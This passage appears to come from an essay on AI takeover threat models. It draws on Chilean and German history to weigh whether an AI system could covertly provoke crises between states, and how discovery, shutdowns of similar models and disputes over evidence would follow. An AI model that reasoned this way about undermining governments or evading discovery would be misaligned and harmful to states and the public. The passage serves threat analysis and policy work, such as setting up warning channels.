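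Some reasons for restraint would not apply to an AI system. Leaders have voters and allies to consider, and many are content with what they have or think an unprovoked attack is wrong. One reason that probably would apply is that it is hard to know how large an advantage is until someone tests it. A government that looks close to collapse may still find loyal troops, as the German government did in January 1919, and an AI system that misjudged this might not get a second attempt.

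### What happens when someone discovers the plot

A failed attempt to weaken a state can leave it stronger. In October 1970 the CIA was encouraging Chilean officers to keep Salvador Allende from taking office. Allende, a socialist, had won the most votes in the presidential election. The army's commander, General René Schneider, insisted on respecting the constitution. Plotters shot him while trying to kidnap him. The army united in support of the constitution, and two days after the shooting the Chilean congress confirmed Allende by 153 votes to 35.

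The coup that Chin cites came three years later, after very high inflation, strikes and a deep split between the parties. The United States spent about $8 million on covert action in Chile in those three years, but a Senate inquiry found no evidence that it was directly involved in the coup. Earlier outside interference had failed while Chile's institutions were intact, and Allende fell after they had broken down.

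Germany had a similar experience in 1917, when British codebreakers intercepted a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. Many Americans had wanted to stay out of the war, but the telegram's publication in March helped change their minds, and the United States declared war in April. That July, an accusation that the Bolsheviks were working for Germany was enough to turn wavering regiments in Petrograd against them. People often set their quarrels aside when they learn that an outsider has been exploiting them, and some Iranians may have done so under attack in 2026.

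An AI system would probably provoke an even stronger reaction, because few people would want it to win. Governments would inspect similar models and shut down many of them. In the waiting model, one discovery would raise δ for every other system, including those that had done nothing. A system that cared about the success of its own copies would have to count that as a drawback.

But discovering that an AI system had caused a crisis would unite people only if they believed it. Suppose an AI system had provoked a confrontation between the United States and China, and American engineers found the proof. Their government would have to persuade Beijing that an AI system, not Washington, was responsible, and a guilty government would make the same claim. Chinese experts would want to examine the system, but the Americans might refuse because it held military secrets. Wasil and colleagues recommend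 setting up channels through which governments can quickly warn one another of AI emergencies. Such a channel would be most useful if the two sides had already agreed on what evidence they would accept.
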